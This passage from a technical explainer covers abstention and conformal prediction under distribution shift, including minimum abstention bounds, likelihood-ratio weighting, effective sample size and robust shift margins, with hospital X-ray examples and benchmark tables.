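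*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class instead.

### Where excess abstention comes from

Kotte splits the abstention of the best possible rule for a given score into three parts: the minimum, a part due to the spread of the losses, and a part due to poor ranking. The spread matters when answers can be partly wrong, because declining a half-wrong answer removes a loss of only 0.5, compared with 1 for a completely wrong answer. The system therefore has to decline more half-wrong answers to reduce the loss by the same amount. The table applies this decomposition to a base risk of 50% and a target of 25%.

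| Losses | Scores | Minimum | Added by spread | Added by ranking | Total abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Perfect ranking | 33% | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Perfect ranking | 33% | 17 points | 0 | 50% |
| 0 or 1 | No information | 33% | 0 | 67 points | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | No information | 33% | 17 points | 50 points | 100% |

In the second row, the system answers the half of its inputs with losses below 0.5, and their average loss is exactly 0.25.

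The minimum abstention rate is higher if losses can't reach 1. Kotte replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss M, which gives (μ − α)/(M − α). With μ = 30%, α = 10% and M = 0.6, the minimum rises from 22% to 40%. This refinement made no difference in Kotte's data, because every dataset where the base risk exceeded the target had some completely wrong outputs, so M was 1.

For a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, the spread adds nothing and all the excess counts as poor ranking. That label can be misleading, because some of the excess can come from noise that no score could have resolved. Such noise caused 28 points of abstention in the example with 600 blurry images. Rabanser and Papernot list noise separately. They compare a model's accuracy at each answer rate with the accuracy that perfect ranking would give, and bound the shortfall by the sum of five terms: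 noise in the labels, the limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

Their experiments also show that recalibration can do little to improve ranking. On a collection of small photographs, temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the inputs, reduced it the most. The shortfall grew when they corrupted images more severely and when they used cancer images from a hospital outside the training data. Setting a new threshold at such a hospital would not reduce the abstention caused by poor ranking.

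Learn then Test and similar methods add some abstention of their own through their margin for chance.

### Base risk in language models

Kotte calculated the minimum abstention for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024, with a target of 10%. Each cell gives the base risk followed by the minimum abstention.

| Task | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
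|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 42% / 36% | 33% / 26% | 26% / 18% | 24% / 16% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 55% / 50% | 45% / 39% | 34% / 27% | 27% / 19% |
| Questions typed into Google (NQ Open) | 84% / 82% | 81% / 79% | 75% / 72% | 70% / 67% |
| Science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 53% / 48% | 47% / 41% | 38% / 31% | 28% / 20% |
| Humanities questions (MMLU-Humanities) | 35% / 28% | 29% / 21% | 22% / 13% | 17% / 8% |
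| Extracting data into a fixed format (JSON) | 6% / 0% | 11% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Today's best models are far stronger, so the base risks are dated, but the relation between the two numbers in each cell still holds. A better model lowers the minimum, which no calibration method can do. The differences between tasks are just as large. If an operator moved the largest model from trivia questions to Google queries, the minimum would rise from 19% to 67%.

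Kotte also checked the bound on 159 combinations of model, dataset and target where the base risk exceeded the target. Even a selector with access to the true losses never abstained less than the bound's minimum. Since the bound is a theorem, this mainly checks the calculations.

The minimum is a poor guide to how much a real system will abstain. In Kotte's original run, the 14-billion-parameter model abstained on 35% of trivia questions at a 15% target, when the minimum was about 22%. At a 10% target it abstained on 99%, although the minimum had risen only to 27%. In the final results, none of the 40 combinations of model and score for question answering passed the test at 10%. The best score for these questions was the share of ten repeated answers that agreed with the model's main answer. If too many mistakes remain when all ten agree, the operator has no stricter cut-off to try. For finding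 names, two scores based on the model's own probabilities ranked outputs barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.54.

### When is high abstention a failure?

For the smallest model in the table, a system that declines 85% of Google queries would be within 3 points of the minimum, even though it looks useless. A system that declines 40% of patients at the clinic with a 5% base risk abstains less, but all of its abstention is excess. Low abstention can also be a warning. If the second hospital's system refers only 10% of patients, at least 200 errors remain among 900 reports, so its selective risk is at least 22%, whatever the estimate from its calibration data.

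Excess abstention isn't always a fault either, since the available data may not support a safe answer. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) makes this argument about choosing cancer patients who are likely to survive past a given date. It warns that a method that rarely selects anyone can keep its average error below the target even when every selection it makes is wrong. The paper argues for abstaining explicitly instead, after which doctors can choose a nearer date, relax the target, collect more data or rely on their own judgement.

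To tell unavoidable abstention from waste, an operator therefore has to know the base risk as well as the abstention rate.

### Why the base risk is unknown without labels

A new site can count its abstentions from the first day, but measuring μ requires true answers. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that unlabelled inputs can't in general replace those answers. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy at the new site only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together determine how likely each answer is for each new input.

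They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler example also works. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and the classifier reports pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow. It is wrong for 20% of patients. At a new hospital, 78% of X-rays have a shadow instead of 60%. If this is a covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia with or without a shadow is the same as before, and the error rate is about 22%. If it is a label shift, 80% of the new patients have pneumonia, and the error rate is 14%. The images are identical in both cases, but for a target error rate of 10%, the minimum abstention is 14% under covariate shift and 4% under label shift.

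Collecting more unlabelled images would not settle which case is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that they would show more precisely which inputs occur, but not how the labels are distributed among them. The operator can get guarantees without new labels only by assuming some link between the two sites, such as covariate shift.

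Practical estimates rely on a link of this kind. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the old error rate. They then estimate the new error rate as the share of new inputs below that threshold. Across their benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's confidence separately for each class, so that rare diseases don't get the same correction as common ones. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

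Both methods depend on the relation between confidence and accuracy being the same at the new site as at the old one. If the classifier is as confident on the second hospital's blurry images as it was at the clinic, the method from Garg and colleagues would estimate a base risk of 5% when the true risk is 30%, and the minimum abstention would appear to be zero.

Local labels avoid this problem, but a small sample gives only a loose bound. If the model makes 30 mistakes on 100 labelled X-rays, Kotte's correction for sampling error gives a minimum abstention rate of about 9% with 95% confidence. With 300 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, the minimum rises to about 18%.

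## Can old calibration data be reweighted to stand in for the new site?

Suppose the two hospitals differ only by a covariate shift in age, with 60% of patients elderly at the second and 20% at the first. The first hospital's calibration data include both age groups, so giving each elderly patient a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and each younger patient a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8) would match the second hospital's proportions without any new labels.

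*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds reweighting to conformal prediction and proves that the coverage guarantee still holds if the weights are correct.

### How the weights enter the threshold

The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (how often x occurs at the new site) / (how often x occurs at the old site).

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores, and the extra score at infinity, an equal share of 1/(n+1). The weighted version gives calibration score i and the extra score the shares

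pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (Σw + w(x)) and p∞ = w(x) / (Σw + w(x)),

where x is the new input and Σw is the sum of the calibration weights. The threshold is the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, first reach 1 − α. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because a constant factor cancels. The threshold can now differ from patient to patient, since w(x) appears in every share.

To see why this works, suppose we mix the new X-ray with the calibration X-rays and forget which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the weight, so each elderly patient's X-ray is six times as likely to be the new one as each younger patient's. The diagnoses don't affect these probabilities, because a given image has the same probability of pneumonia at both hospitals. The new score is therefore a weighted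 random draw from all the scores, and it falls at or below their weighted 90% point with probability at least 90%. Because the new score is unknown, we treat it as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

The ordinary version has a useful upper limit on coverage, but Tibshirani and colleagues could not give one for the weighted version without further conditions on the weights, because a single example can have a large share of the total weight. Coverage can then be far above the target.

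Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and artificially shifted two of the five input variables. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8% when given the true weights.

### Which inputs get a full set

Suppose the first hospital has 99 calibration X-rays whose weights add up to 99, and a new image arrives with a weight of 20. The new image's share of the weight, which is placed at an infinite score, is 20/(99 + 20), or 0.17. The 99 calibration scores hold the other 83%, so with a 10% target their cumulative share never reaches the required 90% at any finite score. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the system has to return the full set and abstain.

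The cut-off in this example is a weight of 11, where the calibration scores hold exactly 90%. In general, the system abstains whenever

w(x) > Σw × α / (1 − α).

This rule does not depend on the classifier's prediction for the image. The system will refer even an easy-to-read X-ray if images like it are more than 11 times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. The weighting therefore adds abstentions for unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong.

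### Effective sample size

A calibration set with unequal weights behaves like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its size is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights, the effective sample size n_eff equals n, the number of calibration points. Suppose the first hospital has 100 calibration X-rays, 20 of them from elderly patients, and each elderly patient's X-ray gets a weight of 3 while the rest get 0.5. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 200, so the effective sample size is 100²/200, or 50. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with n_eff calibration points. Its coverage varied between splits almost exactly as much as the weighted method's did.

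If only 2 of the 100 calibration patients are elderly, each has a weight of 30 and the effective sample size drops to 5.5. Every elderly patient at the second hospital then gets a full set, because the share of weight at infinity is 30/130, or 23%, which exceeds the 10% target. Younger patients still get a finite threshold, but it is at least as high as the larger of the two elderly patients' scores, because the other 98 images hold only about 40% of the total weight.

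The average weight of an image from the new site is about Σw²/Σw. At that weight, the share at infinity is exactly 1/(n_eff + 1), so a typical new image gets a full set once n_eff falls below 1/α − 1. This minimum is 9 for a 10% target and 19 for a 5% target, the same as the minimum number of calibration examples when there is no shift.

The effective sample size can collapse quickly as sites diverge. If one input variable follows a bell curve at both sites, with the same spread but with averages d standard deviations apart, n_eff is roughly n × exp(−d²). For 1,000 calibration images:

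| Difference between the averages, in standard deviations | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 1.5 | 105 |
| 2 | 18 |

Small differences in many variables have the same effect as a large difference in one. If 20 independent variables each differ by half a standard deviation, 1,000 reweighted images provide about as much information as 7 images from the new site. Weighting raw images, which have thousands of pixels, is harder still. *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* (2024) warns that the weights often degenerate, so prediction sets are either empty or contain every class.

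The formula also treats every calibration example as independent, so fifty scans of one patient count as fifty examples, even though they carry little more information than a few.

### Inputs that the old site never had

The guarantee requires that any input that can occur at the new site could also have occurred at the old one. If the first hospital never treated children, the ratio for a child's X-ray is infinite, and reweighting adult X-rays cannot show how well the classifier reads it. The method then returns the full set of labels, because it cannot justify a smaller one.

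Full sets also make overall coverage a misleading measure of the remaining answers. *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources* simulated two sites with less and less overlap, using a coverage target of 90%. Weighted conformal prediction kept overall coverage above 90%, but only because more and more of its intervals were infinite. Coverage among the finite intervals fell below the target. This can happen because full sets always contain the true answer, so all the misses are in the other cases.

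Capping large weights would make the system abstain less, but it would give up the exact guarantee for the hospital's actual patients. In the example with 99 images, a cap of 10 would lower the share at infinity to 9%, and the system would get a finite threshold for an image whose true weight is 20. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) discusses large weights in medical studies, where some kinds of patients almost always or almost never receive a treatment. It uses weights that concentrate on patients who could plausibly have either received the treatment or not. This keeps the weights bounded and may reduce the number of infinite intervals, but the paper states that the resulting guarantee is for a different population.

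### Weighted risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control in the same way. For a loss between 0 and B that never rises as the threshold λ loosens, the weighted method picks the smallest λ for which

(Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B) / (Σw + w(x)) ≤ α.

If the ratio is known and the shift is purely a covariate shift, the expected loss at the new site is then at most α. The last term in the numerator has the same role as the score at infinity. In the example with a weight of 20, that term alone contributes 0.17, so no threshold can meet a 10% target and the system has to abstain.

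The argument also allows weights that depend on the answer as well as the input, provided they are known and have an upper limit. A hospital that knew exactly how much an outbreak had raised the share of pneumonia cases could use such weights to correct for the label shift.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) applies the weights to the decision to accept or decline each output. The new output's loss is unknown, so the method accepts the output only if the test passes for every value the loss could take. It limits the overall error rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious, again with a known ratio. Its bounds depend on the largest possible weighted loss, so large weights require more calibration data. In a worst-case bound like the p-value formula for Learn then Test, weights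 of up to 20 would multiply the required sample by as much as 400.

### When the ratio is an estimate

In practice the operator doesn't know the ratio and has to estimate it, usually by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If this classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the new site, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant. The method needs inputs from the new site but not their diagnoses.

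On the wing-noise data, Tibshirani and colleagues got an average coverage of 91.0% with weights from either logistic regression or random forests. The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes estimated the probability p that an input was new as 1, which made its weight infinite, so the researchers had to limit p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

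*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) restates a bound by Lei and Candès on the damage from wrong weights. If ŵ is the estimated ratio, scaled to average 1 at the old site, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where the average is over inputs at the old site. Suppose the second hospital believes that 50% of its patients are elderly when the true figure is 60%. Its weights are 2.5 and 0.625 instead of 3 and 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.2. With a 90% target, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 80%.

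The operator can't calculate this bound because it contains the true ratio. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that, without some prior knowledge of the shift, any method whose coverage guarantee always holds must, with high probability, return prediction sets of infinite size.

The paper's own methods give coverage that only approaches the target as the data grow. One of them, a doubly robust method, combines the weights with a second model that predicts how likely the score is to exceed the threshold for each input. In the standard construction, it averages these predictions over the new site's unlabelled inputs, then corrects the average using the weighted calibration data. Bad weights do little harm if the second model is right, because there is no systematic error to correct, and if the weights are right, the correction removes the second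 model's errors. The method still assumes that the measured inputs account for the whole difference between the sites.

Lou and Luo (2026) prove a related result for finite samples in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*. Their bound multiplies the error in the weights by a measure of how much the miss rate depends on the input. Suppose the threshold misses the correct diagnosis for 22% of elderly patients and 5% of younger ones. A hospital that assumes half its patients are elderly would expect a miss rate of 13.5%, but if 60% are elderly, the true rate is 15.2%. The 1.7-point difference equals the weight error of 0.2 times half the 17-point gap between the groups, and is far less than the 10 points that the general bound allows. If the score were equally reliable for both groups, wrong weights would not affect the expected miss rate. An operator may therefore gain as much from a better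 score as from a better estimate of the ratio.

### Allowing for chance and for wrong weights

As in the unweighted version, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and a low effective sample size makes the coverage of individual thresholds vary widely. Lou and Luo address this by generating many plausible versions of the new site's risk. In each version, they multiply every calibration weight by a random number from an exponential distribution, rescale the weights to sum to one, and recalculate the risk at every threshold, including the unseen example with the worst possible loss. They then choose the smallest threshold that meets the target in, say, 95% of the versions.

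In the experiments, a threshold failed if its true risk at the new site exceeded the 10% target. The goal was for at most 5% of thresholds to fail.

| Method | Simulated regression | Clothing photographs | Wealth estimates from satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method without weights | 92.3% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Weighted risk control | 42.8% | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| Bayesian method with weights | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% |

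Weighted risk control kept average risk below 10% in all three experiments, as intended. But an operator who calibrates once had up to a 45% chance of getting a threshold that was too loose. The weighted Bayesian method avoided most of these failures by being more conservative, with intervals averaging 13.4 in the simulation, compared with 11.0 for weighted risk control. In another simulation, with only 10 calibration examples and an effective sample size of about 7, it found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials.

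More calibration data from the old site made the unweighted methods worse. In the same simulation, the unweighted Bayesian method failed in 28% of trials with 10 examples and in every trial with 250, because the extra data reduced its uncertainty about the wrong population.

The random versions account for chance in the calibration sample but not for error in the estimated weights. When Lou and Luo gave the classifier that estimates the ratio less information about the clothing photographs, the weights became too even and the failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0%. The effective sample size did not reveal the problem, staying near 80% of the calibration set. A high effective sample size can mean either that the sites are similar or that the classifier failed to detect their differences.

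*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) does allow for wrong weights. Its method puts a range around each estimated weight and takes the most cautious result possible with weights in those ranges. Suppose again that the 99 calibration weights add up to 99, that a new image has an estimated weight of 6, and that the target is 10%. The share at infinity is 5.7%, so the image gets a finite threshold. If every weight could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the share could be as high as 9/(9 + 66), or 12%, and the system has to abstain.

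In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, one version of the method reached 83.3% without weights, 91.3% with estimated weights and 95.3% with ranges for the weights. The guarantee holds only if the ranges contain all the true weights at once with the stated confidence. The ranges in the experiments came from a fitted model, and they reach that confidence only as the sample grows.

### Mixtures of known groups

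Estimating a ratio is much easier if the new site is a new mixture of groups that the operator already has data on. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to predict which group an input comes from. With K groups, nₖ calibration examples from group k, and mₖ(q) of them scoring at or below q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

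Σₖ λ̂ₖ mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where λ̂ₖ is the predicted share of group k. In one version the shares come from the single new input, and in another from the average prediction over a batch of new inputs. The first version requires a perfect group classifier, or at least one whose predictions are right on average at every level of confidence in every possible mixture. For the second, it is enough if the average predicted shares are right in every mixture.

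Wang and colleagues tested both on photographs from 26 groups, using 100 random mixtures and a 90% coverage target. With one common image classifier and score, average coverage without weighting was 90.5%, but the standard deviation across mixtures was 2.6 points. Predicting the group for each input cut this to 0.9 points, and averaging over a batch cut it to 0.6, as low as with the true mixture. Using the hardest group's threshold everywhere also met the target, but coverage was far above it.

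For hospitals, the groups might be scanner models. The diagnosis for a given image may differ between groups, as long as it stays the same within each group and the group classifier can tell the groups apart. A scanner model that no calibration hospital owned violates the assumption, and the group classifier would still assign its images to the known models.

If nobody has recorded the groups, Wang and colleagues weight calibration examples by their similarity to the new input and discard the least similar ones. They used this version to flag false answers from a language model on mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions. The share of false answers it caught varied less between mixtures than the share an unweighted threshold caught, but the method has no coverage guarantee.

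### A test on seven engineering problems

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods under three degrees of shift. In the first, the training and test data come from the same population. In the soft shift, the test data overlap the training data but are concentrated at one end, for example at high temperatures. In the hard shift, every test input is beyond the training range in five datasets, and the relation between inputs and answers changes in the other two. The target coverage was 95%. The table shows six of the methods, with interval widths as a share of the full range of answers.

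| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Average width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees without calibration (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Five neural networks combined | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal prediction with adaptive widths | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
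| Weighted conformal prediction, when it answers | 96% | 95% | 88% | 0.36 |

Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain far from its training data, had the best hard-shift coverage of the 11 methods that always answer. It still missed the target by 20 points, and its intervals spanned two thirds of the range on average. Weighted conformal prediction had better coverage on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases under hard shift and answered none on three datasets. The next table gives its results by dataset, with coverage again only for answered cases.

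| Dataset | n_eff, soft | Abstention, soft | Coverage, soft | n_eff, hard | Abstention, hard | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Heating of buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power-plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Drag on yachts | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Wear in ship turbines | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
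| Remaining life of jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, abstention closely follows the effective sample size. The method abstained on more than half of the cases only in the two datasets where the effective sample size was below 19, the minimum for a 5% target. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the true ratio, using it raised average abstention from 26% to 28%.

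Effective sample size is a poor guide under hard shift. For concrete, it was higher under hard shift than under soft shift (60 against 38), even though abstention rose from 26% to 97%. The formula uses only the calibration weights, which can look fairly uniform even when all the new inputs lie away from the calibration data. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting the effective sample size with every weighted threshold, but an operator should also check the weights of the new inputs.

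These abstentions varied in usefulness. On the heating and yacht data, unweighted conformal prediction with the same underlying model covered 4% and 0% of the hard cases, so abstaining was clearly right. At the power plant, the models' typical error grew only 1.4-fold, but the method still abstained on 95% of cases. On the concrete data, it answered only about eight cases per run and still missed a third of them.

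The jet-engine data also show why calibration examples from the same source shouldn't count as independent. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engines in both the training and the calibration data, the conformal methods lost 2 to 6 points of coverage on unseen engines, even without a shift.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

All of these weights are computed from inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues needs both a true covariate shift and an accurate ratio; the paper's own approach uses weights fixed in advance. If the second hospital differs only in its stricter definition of pneumonia, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, so reweighting leaves the old threshold and its error unchanged. Lou and Luo point out that their method's diagnostics can also look normal in this situation.

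The air-quality sensor was a mild case of this. Almost all its winter readings fell within the range of the earlier ones, but cold weather and ageing changed how the readings related to the true carbon monoxide level. The weighted method covered 95% of the hours it answered, though the theory did not guarantee this.

Reweighting can even move the estimated risk in the wrong direction. The earlier classifier, which reports pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow, is wrong for 20% of the first hospital's patients. Suppose only 20% of patients at the new hospital have pneumonia, instead of half, so the share of X-rays with a shadow falls from 60% to 42%. Reweighting the old data to match the new share gives an estimated error rate of 18%, because at the first hospital the classifier was wrong less often on images without a shadow. The true rate is 26%, because 80% of the new patients are healthy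 and the classifier gives 30% of healthy patients a false diagnosis. An operator who trusted the estimate would loosen the threshold even though the classifier had become less reliable.

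## Can a safety margin cover sites nobody has seen?

An operator who can't estimate how the second hospital differs from the first can still assume a limit on how large the difference is, and choose a threshold that works at every site within that limit. This requires no data from the new site, not even unlabelled X-rays. It also allows for changes that likelihood-ratio weights don't account for, such as a stricter definition of pneumonia. But the threshold has to be strict enough for the worst site within the limit, so it may be much stricter than the second hospital needs.

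### From a distance to a percentile

The simplest measure of difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance equivalently as the smallest share of cases we would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. At a distance of 0.08, 92% of the cases can be the same at both hospitals, and the other 8% can be anything.

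Let A be the event that the true answer's score is at or below the threshold. The probability of A is the coverage, so if the distance between the sites is at most ε, coverage at the new site is at most ε lower than at the old one. To guarantee 1 − α at the new site, the threshold needs coverage of 1 − α + ε at the old one. With a 10% target and ε = 0.08, the threshold moves from the 90th percentile of the old scores to the 98th. With ε = 0.10, the threshold would have to cover every case at the old site, and even that might not be enough in a finite sample. One in ten of the new patients could have a score higher than any seen before, so no finite threshold is safe without further assumptions.

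With real calibration data, the operator uses the ordinary conformal formula with α − ε in place of α. For the hospital's 19 scores and ε = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.91. The system now refers the image it gave a 90% probability of pneumonia, because "no pneumonia" scores 0.90 and stays in the set. With only 19 scores, any larger ε makes the threshold infinite. A finite threshold at ε = 0.08 would require at least 49 calibration images.

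Real shifts can exceed such margins. When the classifier stayed confident on the second hospital's blurry images, coverage fell from 90% to 76%. The distance was therefore at least 0.14, too large for any margin to cover at a 10% target. The hard shifts in the engineering benchmark lowered coverage by at least 20 points. Lawal and colleagues note that under such a shift, no method that learns only from the old site can guarantee coverage.

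Selective risk is even harder to protect. Suppose the system at the first hospital acts on 20% of patients and gives 2% of all patients a wrong report, so its selective risk is 10%. At a site 0.08 away, another 8% of patients could get wrong reports instead of correct ones, which would raise selective risk to 50%. A stricter threshold can make this worse, because the same 8% is then a larger share of the reports. Even a system that made no errors at the first hospital would have to act on at least 80% of patients there (0.08/0.10), or abstain on everyone, to guarantee a selective risk of at most 10% at every site within that distance.

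### When the calibration cases differ from one another

The argument so far assumes that all the calibration data come from one distribution. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani drop that assumption in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. They give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and give the new example a weight of 1. They then prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σw).

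Z is the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing and the usual guarantee returns. If the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. (For data from a single site, the direct argument above is tighter because it avoids the factor of two.)

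Suppose the second hospital borrows 500 X-rays from a similar hospital at a distance of 0.02 and 500 from a very different one at a distance of 0.20. With all weights equal to 1, coverage could fall by up to 22 percentage points under the bound. Cutting the weight of each X-ray from the very different hospital to 0.1 reduces this to about 7 points. However, lower weights leave less usable data, and with a target error rate of 10%, the weights must add up to at least 9 for the threshold to be finite. If all the weights are zero, the bound on the loss is also zero, but every prediction set contains every possible label.

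The same method can give more weight to recent cases. If each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next one, and the hospital replaced its scanner k cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ. This is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a 90% target, Barber and colleagues found average coverage of 83.5% without weights and 88.4% with them, and the weighted intervals were 14% wider. When they also refitted the model with more weight on recent cases, coverage reached 90.6% and the intervals were 31% narrower than the unweighted ones. Updating the model helped more there than widening the intervals around an outdated one. But both weighting and refitting need recent labelled cases, and a hospital that has just installed the system has none of its own.

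The operator usually can't calculate the bound, because it depends on distances between joint distributions of inputs and answers, and the new site's answers are unknown. Barber and colleagues recommend the method when the operator has some prior idea, even a rough one, of which data are most relevant. They warn that the guarantee is meaningless if the bound is very large, and they leave open whether the data can show when it is.

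A tighter version of the bound uses only the distance between the scores. That distance can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data, for example if the second hospital prints a different logo on its X-rays but the logo doesn't affect the classifier's scores.

### Divergence margins

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the difference between sites with an *f-divergence*, which is the average of f(r) over the old site, where r is the likelihood ratio and f is a convex function that is zero at r = 1. One common choice, f(r) = ½(r − 1)², gives the chi-squared divergence. If a threshold has coverage β at the old site, its coverage at any site within a chi-squared divergence of ρ (the *radius*) is at least

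g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. The operator picks the smallest β for which g(β) is at least 1 − α. The table gives the result for a 10% target, along with the smallest calibration set that yields a finite threshold.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Percentile of the old scores | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90 | 9 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 95 | 19 |
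| Total variation 0.08 | 98 | 49 |
| Total variation 0.10 | No finite threshold | – |
| Chi-squared 0.01 | 93.5 | 15 |
| Chi-squared 0.1 | 97.3 | 36 |
| Chi-squared 0.5 | 99.2 | 118 |
| Chi-squared 1 | 99.5 | 218 |

The chi-squared margin always gives a finite threshold because it assumes that any score at the new site can also occur at the old one. Common scores can become rare and vice versa, but a score that never occurs at the old site would make the divergence infinite. The finite thresholds in the last four rows depend on this assumption.

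A worst-case margin can be far larger than necessary. In the earlier covariate shift from 20% to 60% elderly patients, the chi-squared divergence is 0.5, which would require a threshold at the 99.2nd percentile, and the total variation distance is 0.40, which would require an infinite threshold. With the earlier miss rates of 22% for elderly patients and 5% for younger ones, coverage falls by only 6.8 points. The margin is so large because it also covers a site where the classifier gets all the extra patients wrong.

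If the radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. A threshold built for ρ = 0.1 still guarantees 81% coverage when the true divergence is 0.5, whereas the ordinary threshold guarantees only 60%.

Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on new versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary thresholds covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust thresholds had higher coverage on both, and their prediction sets were not much larger. The creators of the new versions had tried to reproduce the original procedure exactly, so these shifts were mild compared with a change of hospital.

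### Margins for different kinds of change

Total variation treats any change to an image as a complete replacement. If the second hospital's scanner makes every image very slightly darker, no two images match and the distance between the raw data can reach its maximum of 1, even if the scores hardly move. Aolaritei and colleagues therefore use two margins. A share ε of the scores can change to anything, and the rest can rise by at most η. The worst-case threshold is then

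(the 1 − α + ε quantile of the old scores) + η.

For the hospital's 19 scores, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this gives 0.91 + 0.05, or 0.96.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations, with a threshold calibrated at familiar ones. The margins that gave exactly 90% coverage produced sets of about 7 labels out of 182, and larger margins made the sets unnecessarily big. Seven candidates may help a biologist sorting photographs, but a system that acts only on a single answer would probably have to abstain often. They also found the right margins by checking coverage on the new locations' labels, which an operator would not have in advance. They leave estimating the margins to future work.

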